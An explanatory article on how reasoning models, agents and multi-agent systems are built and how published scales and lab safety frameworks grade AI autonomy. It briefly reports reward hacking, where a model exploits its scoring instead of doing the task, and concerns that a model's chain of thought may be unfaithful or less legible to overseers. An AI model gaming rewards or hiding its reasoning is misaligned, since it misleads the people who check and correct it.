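# Reasoning Models, Multi-Agent Systems and AI Autonomy: How Autonomy Is Measured and Why Experts Disagree

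## What reasoning models, agents and multi-agent systems are

Reasoning models, agents and multi-agent systems are ways of building on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. An agent is a model with software tools, run in a loop so that it can act, see the result and act again. A multi-agent system uses several agents for one task. People in the field often describe all three as steps toward AI that needs less human direction, but each contributes something different, and a system can have one without the others.

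### From text predictor to reasoning model

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal weights until it predicts well. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that text came to more than 32 trillion tokens, or word fragments. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its knowledge but does not make it helpful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Italy?" The model may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers correct this by training the model further on examples of good answers and on pairs of answers that people have ranked. The result is a plain chatbot, which starts its answer immediately.

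For example, a billing program adds one month to an invoice's date to get the due date. For an invoice dated 31 January, a software test expects a due date at the end of February, but the program returns 3 March. The developer pastes the faulty function into the chatbot, which returns a patch that uses the 28th if the month is February. The test passes, but the patch will fail in every leap year.

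In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning in a long "chain of thought" before it replies. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited this reasoning to reinforcement learning, training in which a model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The post gave few details of the training procedure. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

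DeepSeek's training method depends on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, choosing words with enough randomness that the solutions differed. A program then scored each solution on its result and format, but not on the quality of its reasoning. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. To earn the format reward, a solution had to put the reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another.

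The next step compares each working with its siblings:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 workings reach the right answer and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25. Each successful working gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the word choices in the successful workings more likely and those in the failures less likely. To keep training stable, a cap limits how much any single update can gain by changing the model's behavior, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. If all 16 workings succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

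DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each on a model that had only been pretrained. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew much longer, although length was not rewarded, and came to include checks, second attempts and frequent use of the word "wait." Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training adds new ability or makes the model better at using abilities it gained in pretraining.

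In the billing program example, a reasoning model might start with the same February patch, try it on the year 2028, find that February has 29 days that year, and decide to get the last day of the month from the calendar library instead. This better answer takes more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on a problem.

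The dependence on checkable answers is also the recipe's main limit. R1-Zero wrote poorly outside mathematics and code and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. To turn it into the usable R1, DeepSeek added example conversations and a reward for sticking to one language. For general requests, it also used reward models, which estimate what people would prefer. It did not use these for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For the same reason, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Similarly, in OpenAI's early results, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not on some ordinary writing tasks. Judgment tasks, such as choosing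 a research direction, have no quick automatic check. Even where one exists, *What Broke & Why* notes that it can check the wrong thing, although no one can flatter it.

By late 2026 the method is common practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses nearly the same words to describe how the company trains its reasoning models as OpenAI used for o3 and o4-mini, two direct successors of o1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists reinforcement learning that uses multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. DeepSeek still uses the group comparison described above. For DeepSeek-V4, it trains separate specialist models this way, then combines their skills in one model through further training.

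The term "reasoning model" now describes a setting more than a type of product. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes, one of which skips the reasoning. Users of its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), can adjust the reasoning effort, and higher effort makes the output longer and more accurate. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, covers thirteen models from five developers, including some small, cheap models. All thirteen had a thinking setting, which the testers raised to its maximum.

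The chain of thought, or "written working", is text that the model produces on the way to an answer, and it may not be a full record of the computation behind that answer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reported that part of GPT-6 Astra's processing loops through the same layers several times without producing text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that such reports had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping hides much, and points out that even before looping was used, no one could guarantee that the chain of thought was faithful.

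### From model to agent

The reasoning model in the billing example didn't run any code. It had only the one function the developer pasted in. The developer then had to copy the patch back, run the tests and report the results, which are steps an agent does itself.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by who decides the next step. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence in advance and the model completes each step. In an agent, the model chooses which tool to use next and when to stop. The model receives the task and a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a command," and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit someone has set, such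 as a maximum number of rounds.

The software around the model is called the scaffold or, in much of the industry, the "harness". InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a loop of this kind with extra machinery for managing context. Codex needs that machinery because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long job exceeds that limit. Usually the model has summarized the work so far and continued from the summary, but the summary can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced an alternative for Codex in September 2026, in which the model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. An agent's "memory" usually means arrangements like these, which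 are part of the scaffold and don't change the model's weights.

Small choices in a scaffold can change an agent's results a good deal. While building a programming agent, Anthropic found that its model made mistakes with file locations after the agent had moved to a different folder. Without changing the model, the engineers made the tool accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Any score for an agent therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

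Given the billing bug, an agent opens the project, runs the test and sees it fail. It edits the function and runs the whole set of tests. The original test now passes, but another fails in the code for reminder emails, which had been subtracting three days to make up for the old bug. The developer would never have thought to paste that file into a chat window. The agent removes the workaround, runs everything again, gets a clean result and reports back. It did better than the reasoning model because running the tests exposed a problem that no amount of work on the first function would have revealed. Programming suits agents because they can use tests to check their progress at each round, though Anthropic adds that human review remains crucial for checking that a fix suits the wider system.

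Developers have combined reasoning with acting. OpenAI's o3 could already search the web or run a short program in the middle of its chain of thought. Developers now also train models inside the loop, with the same kind of reward as before. In Raschka's description of training a model to operate a computer, the model gets a task and a screenshot, predicts a click or keystroke, receives a new screenshot, and continues until it succeeds or fails. The outcome serves as the training signal.

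### Several agents on one job

Anthropic defines a multi-agent system as several agents working together, each a model using tools in a loop. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this definition approvingly. People use the term "multi-agent system" for at least four arrangements, some of which barely need agents.

The simplest multi-agent system is a set of independent copies of a model. Each copy works on the whole problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer is chosen. On the 2024 AIME, this kind of voting raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%, and voting among 64 samples raised o1's from 74% to 83%. OpenAI got o1 to 93% by drawing 1,000 samples and ranking them with a learned scoring function, which is selection more than voting. Voting works well when the answers are numbers that either match or don't. Sixteen different patches for a billing program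 have no obvious majority, so choosing between them requires tests or a judge.

In the second arrangement, a lead agent divides the job among subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines one version, called an agent swarm, in which one orchestrator plans the work, creates subagents while the job is running, and combines their results. The orchestrator can give each subagent its own role, tools, instructions and model, and the subagents can work at the same time. For the billing bug, the lead might send one subagent to find every place that uses the date function, another to search the project's history for when the bug first appeared, and a third to write tests for leap years and year ends. Each works in its own context window and returns a short report, and the lead makes the edit. For a bug this small, the extra agents would mostly add cost, and Anthropic generally advises adding complexity only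 when it demonstrably improves the outcome. The approach makes more sense for a broad search or a change across hundreds of files.

Some of these teams are large. The Chinese company Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they are little guide to the quality of the teams' work. Moonshot also trained K2.5's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, with a measure that penalizes splitting a job into pieces that only look parallel. So developers now train models to delegate, as well as writing delegation into the scaffold.

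Agents can also work as peers, with no lead agent in charge of the plan. They exchange messages, comment on one another's proposals or debate the answer. One agent can then correct another's mistake, but a mistake stated confidently can also spread to the whole group, which cannot happen among copies that never communicate.

In the last arrangement, a worker model writes a draft, a checker model criticizes it, and the worker revises it, for as many rounds as needed. Anthropic recommends this when the criteria are clear and criticism demonstrably improves the draft. On the billing bug, a checker would have caught the chatbot's bad patch if it had checked for leap years, but would have approved the patch if it had overlooked them too.

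Products combine these forms freely, and many use only the simpler ones. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes three patterns that cover most of what the company's customers run: steps in sequence, steps in parallel, and a worker paired with a checker.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction, approval or correction. The two are easy to confuse because impressive demonstrations tend to show both at once, but even in ordinary cases a system can have much of one and little of the other.

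A highly capable system can have almost no autonomy. Suppose the developer gives the billing bug to the strongest model on the market but sets the scaffold to ask for approval before every command. The agent has to wait for the developer to click "yes" before it opens a file, and again before it runs a test. By contrast, a ten-line script that no one has looked at in six years runs without any supervision on the same company's server, although all it can do is delete temporary files at three every morning.

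The developer could move the first system most of the way toward the second by changing one setting, without making the model more capable. How independently a system runs therefore depends partly on the permissions people give it, and a long unattended run is evidence of ability only if the work was hard and the result was correct. Most products fall between these two extremes, and published autonomy scales try to divide that range into levels. For example, GPT-6 Astra in Codex can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI says that if no answer comes, the model makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits for a person's input on consequential decisions.

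An agent's capability limits how much autonomy is worth granting it. Anthropic warns that errors can compound when an agent works alone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will finish a 50-step job without error about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 8%. Real agents do better when they can notice a failed test and go back, and worse when they get no sign that they have made a mistake.

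## Scales that define levels of autonomy

Published scales of autonomy differ in whether they grade the permissions people give an agent, what it can do without help, or both. Most number their levels from 0 or 1 up to about 5, so "level 3" looks comparable across scales even when one describes how often a person steps in and another describes how skilled the system is.

### The debt to driving automation

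Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank made for operating undersea equipment remotely. Most AI researchers cite the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale for cars. At Level 0, the driver does everything. A Level 1 car has one automated aid, and a Level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a Level 5 car needs no driver under any conditions.

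Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, wanted a similar shared standard for general AI because the driving levels had allowed clearer discussion of policy and progress. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels more directly. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates, to A.5, a system that performs all tasks without oversight. An A.4 system resembles a Level 4 car in that it works independently in certain circumstances. The principal oversees it in others.

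The comparison with self-driving cars fails in a few places. Driving is one activity, and engineers can list the conditions under which a car may drive itself, such as mapped streets in dry weather. A general-purpose agent may handle tasks as different as fixing code and disputing an invoice, and nobody has a comparable list for it. A carmaker also largely determines a car's level of autonomy in advance, whereas a user can change an agent's level by changing one setting or adding one tool.

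The researchers who borrowed the driving levels mostly don't treat a higher level as better, though the levels are easy to read that way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are limited and its goals are reliably aligned with people's. Morris and colleagues point out that even if Level 5 cars existed, people would want Level 0 cars for driving lessons and tests.

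### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another agent. They illustrate their five levels with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. The model, tools and computer also stay the same across the levels, and only what the user does changes.

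At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares a plan with the agent and can edit it. The user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, but can take over the agent's part at any time.

At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further. The user can comment and pause the agent but may not be able to take over the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user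 to confirm it. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

Since the same model can work at any of these levels, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

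This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that more capable models must act more independently, but it doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. Feng and colleagues accept that both capability and environment influence autonomy.

That influence complicates the test they propose for assigning a level. In an "assisted evaluation," the evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the evaluator runs it again with the approvals and rejections of level 4, then with level 3 advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. If a developer swaps in a better model without changing any permissions, the agent may pass with less help and move up a level, although nobody has made a new decision about its autonomy. An easier set of tasks or a lower pass mark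 could have the same effect.

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels for "autonomy certificates." A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case," a documented argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent's behavior matched the case.

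They expect certificates to be especially helpful to developers of multi-agent systems. In a team of only level 1 agents, every agent waits for instructions. A team of level 5 agents may communicate so little that people find it hard to steer or audit. With a certificate, a developer would know how another company's agent is likely to behave before connecting to it.

Certificates are hard to keep up to date. A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate one, and the developer must then apply again. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. Many coding agents let users add tools themselves, so certifying such a product would mean either freezing its tools or covering every combination a user might install.

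### Separate ladders for ability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start with a system's ability. They grade progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level of performance.

The scale has six performance levels. Level 0 is no AI, and a Level 1 or "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, counts as superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT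 as Emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks.

Autonomy has its own scale, also from 0 to 5. Level 0 is "No AI." At Level 1, the AI is a tool that automates the dull parts of a task a person controls. At Level 2, it is a consultant that plays a substantive role when a person calls on it. At Level 3, it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4, "Expert," the AI leads and the person gives guidance or does subtasks. At Level 5, "Agent," the AI is fully autonomous.

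The capability and autonomy scales are connected, because greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level is used. Morris and colleagues thought the consultant role would probably work with Emerging AGI and the Level 4 role with Expert AGI. They expected full autonomy to require Exceptional AGI or better. They agree with Feng and colleagues that people choose the level, but they put more emphasis on how capability limits that choice.

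By late 2026 people routinely let coding agents run unattended, but that doesn't necessarily mean Level 5 has arrived early. Morris and colleagues expected general systems to have uneven skills, and thought this could unlock more autonomy on the tasks a system does best. They also require a Level 5 system to act as people intend without continuous oversight, and to consult them when it should.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this scheme with stating exactly what part autonomy plays in it. It also notes that there is no institutional procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark and declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, so much of the rating is left to whoever applies the scheme.

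### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale. The stages, in order, are chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

This scale is a large part of why people treat reasoning models, agents and multi-agent systems as successive steps. Its order is a forecast of how AI will develop. The stages also describe different kinds of thing: "reasoner" refers to problem-solving skill, "agent" to a way of operating, "innovator" to a kind of output and "organization" to the amount of work a system could take over. A system need not go through them in order. Copies of a model that vote on an answer form a multi-agent system without using any tools. Moonshot's large teams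 of subagents are structured like an organization, whether or not they could do the work of one.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also puts delegation at the top of its scale, but in a much narrower sense. Its levels run from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4, where it may act and pass on bounded authority to subordinates. An agent reaches A4 when its owner allows it to delegate, regardless of how well it does so.

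### Thresholds for automating AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks, which set out capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. All three include thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. These thresholds are based on the AI's effect on research, unlike scales based on how involved the user is.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has two such thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at a similar total cost. Google recommends stronger security for the automation level because someone who stole such a model could quickly use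 it to develop much more powerful ones.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets a threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research ..." at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

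Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of gains into one, which making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model is High for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. The signs of that would be a superhuman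 research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In a May 2026 companion document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's narrowly superhuman systems. It also objects that OpenAI itself decides whether it has reached the threshold, and calls for independent bodies to make that decision. The wording of the other two frameworks also leaves room for judgment, notably Google's "substantially."

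In 2025, Feng and colleagues made a different criticism of earlier versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. If a safety test measures only what an agent achieves alone, a level 5 agent that earns money by itself will seem more dangerous than a level 4 agent that fails without a person. But if the level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to succeed, the risks are similar. The thresholds for acceleration partly address this criticism because they apply to faster progress even if people approve every step.

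### One coding agent on four scales

The agent that repaired the billing program can run with approval required for every command or with approvals off. The model, the tools and the bug are the same in both cases.

| Scale | Approvals on | Approvals off |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng) | Closest to level 1, operator | Usually level 4, approver |
| Autonomy (Morris) | Level 2, consultant | Level 4, expert |
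| OpenAI's five stages | Stage 3, agents | Stage 3, agents |
| Thresholds for AI research | Not reached | Not reached |

The agent's level changes most on the user-role scale, though neither placement is exact. At level 1, an agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them, as this agent does with approvals on. But level 1 also leaves the planning to the user, and this agent worked out the repair itself. If it asked only before risky commands, such as deleting files, it would already be at level 4 with approvals on.

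Turning approvals off does not usually make the agent level 5, because the developer can still interrupt it and it will still stop if it needs a password. To bring it to level 5, the developer would have to remove every control except the off-switch.

On the Morris scale, the developer leads while approvals are on and the agent leads once they are off, but the agent's performance rating stays the same. Turning approvals off still leaves the agent well short of Level 5, which requires the judgment to know when to consult someone, and changing the controls doesn't provide that. The top levels of the two scales therefore differ on consultation, since a level 5 agent on the Feng scale never consults its user, while one on the Morris scale must know when to. The scales also use the word "consultant" differently, for the user on the Feng scale and for the AI on the Morris scale.

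The agent is at OpenAI's third stage whether or not a person approves each command, because it takes actions, and approvals only affect when it takes them. Approvals also make no direct difference under the safety thresholds, since fixing a billing bug is far short of replacing a research team. They could matter indirectly if thousands of such agents worked inside an AI company, because waiting for approvals would slow the agents down, and Google's and Anthropic's thresholds for acceleration depend on the actual speed of research.

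### Several numbers instead of one

One objection to all these scales is that a single number hides variation. The billing agent might deserve full freedom with tests but very little with customers' payments, and an average of the two would be useless to its owner. A single number can also combine largely unrelated properties, such as how often an agent asks for permission and how much damage it could do.

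To keep different properties separate, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's Go-playing program) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy, because it affects only a simulated board, and 1 for generality, while Claude gets 3 for both. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality.

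The profiles also make it easier to describe what a new feature changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think advanced reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because a system that can work around obstacles needs less guidance. They also expect memory to raise goal complexity by letting an agent carry out plans over longer periods. These expectations are based on reasoning, and the profile ratings are the two researchers' own judgments.

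In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether several people would give agents the same ratings. They scored agents by reading the code that runs them, without starting the agents, which costs less and avoids the risk of harm during a test. Their scheme rates five attributes at three levels each. Two concern impact (which actions the agent can take and how closed off its environment is), and three concern oversight (whether its sequence of steps is fixed, whether it consults a person, and how well people can monitor it).

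The open-source framework AutoGen can be set to request human input always, only at termination, or never. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight let the agent run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user.

A single score would have hidden much of the difference between the applications in this small sample. GPT-Academic always consulted its user but could run any code, with access to both the internet and the local machine. AutoTx never consulted its user but had only preset tools and ran inside a protected container. AutoTx is the more autonomous of the two if autonomy means lack of supervision, but not if it is judged by the possible consequences of an application's actions.

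The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on which actions the agent can take (0.30) than on whether it consults a person (0.65), because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. Code also gives a limited picture of supervision, since one agent may talk to the user while several others work without consulting anyone. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first check but argue that evaluators must observe an agent working with a user to establish its level.

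Neither profiles nor code inspection solves the problem of variation across tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 means that a system can do "the majority of tasks" independently, which still depends on which tasks someone counts. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is stricter and sets numerical minimums on several measures for each of its five levels. Its third level up from simple automation, for example, requires a project lasting at least 30 days and improvement across several domains. A strong result on one measure therefore can't make up for a weak one on another, but someone still has to choose and defend the default minimums.

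Morris and colleagues answer the objection by treating a general rating as a summary of performance on most tasks. They recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind the rating in each model's documentation. Feng and colleagues can reply that their level applies to one agent in one environment, and that a developer can set different levels for different uses. On that view, the billing agent could be at level 4 for running tests and level 2 for changing payment records, and its owner would need to know both levels.

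## Experiments on what reasoning training adds

Because errors compound when an agent works alone, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the jobs it can finish without help. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never repairs an error, its chance of getting through t steps is p multiplied by itself t times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length of job the agent can manage, where ln is the natural logarithm:

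number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of completing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the job can be about 693 steps long. That is ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. For an 80% chance of success, the lengths fall to about a third, or 22 and 223 steps.

Skeptics have used this arithmetic to argue against language models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." By contrast, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if the formula holds, the length of task that agents can finish could keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

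### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how real models behave over many steps, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models in the first test got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, the accuracy of even the best of them fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had got each turn right 99% of the time, its accuracy would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

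The models became less accurate as the task went on, either because the input was growing longer or because of their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still close to perfect, but even they did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, including its mistakes.

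Turning on thinking mode removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Or they may work out each turn afresh because they don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason, which gives some support to the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a scaffold that deletes old turns can provide part of the benefit.

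Sinha and colleagues also put many words into a single turn and measured the largest number of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 handled more than 100. Among the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

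Real agents break both of the formula's assumptions. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave a lasting error, so it can manage about 693 steps instead of 69, although it is no better at any single step. An agent whose mistakes cause more mistakes will manage fewer steps than the formula predicts. Tests let the billing agent repair its work, but no test would have caught a misunderstanding about which due date the company wanted, and every later step would have built on that mistake.

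The word sums also leave out much of what makes long tasks hard. Sinha and colleagues say that success on them is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where the agent's own plan affects how many steps there are and how hard each one is.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Three months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had taken models' failures on long puzzles as evidence of a limit on reasoning itself. For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for n disks is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. The others were a checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle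 and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

Shojaee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, 25 times at each puzzle size, and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

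In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. He was right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also states, but the Apple researchers scored those cases as failures. This mistake doesn't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

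Lawsen's other main objection was that models run out of room to write down so many moves. By his own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token allowance is enough for 12 disks, but most models failed before 9. He acknowledged the gap and argued that models cut their answers short, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long." He also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk tower, and nearly all their programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing it shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it could carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

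Sinha and colleagues' explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi results better than either of these. In their account, the models knew the plan but made mistakes carrying it out, which would also explain why being given the algorithm didn't help. But mistakes over a long sequence can't explain why models failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples in training.

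Later systems have solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles far larger than those at which models had collapsed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It gave each move to a separate agent and sampled answers repeatedly until one had enough votes. Under the formula, a model working alone would need to make fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing. Voting on each move removed errors before they could affect the next one, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on the result of a long sum helped very little.

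That shows the collapse doesn't limit what people can build from language models. It doesn't show that one model could write out a million moves by itself. The Tower of Hanoi also suits this method unusually well. The rules and the current position determine the best next move, so independent votes tend to agree, but few office jobs can be divided into steps like this.

### New ability or better use of an old one

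If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using abilities it already has, the pretrained model limits what further training can achieve. That limit might still allow a lot of useful work, since an agent that works unattended mostly needs to be dependable.

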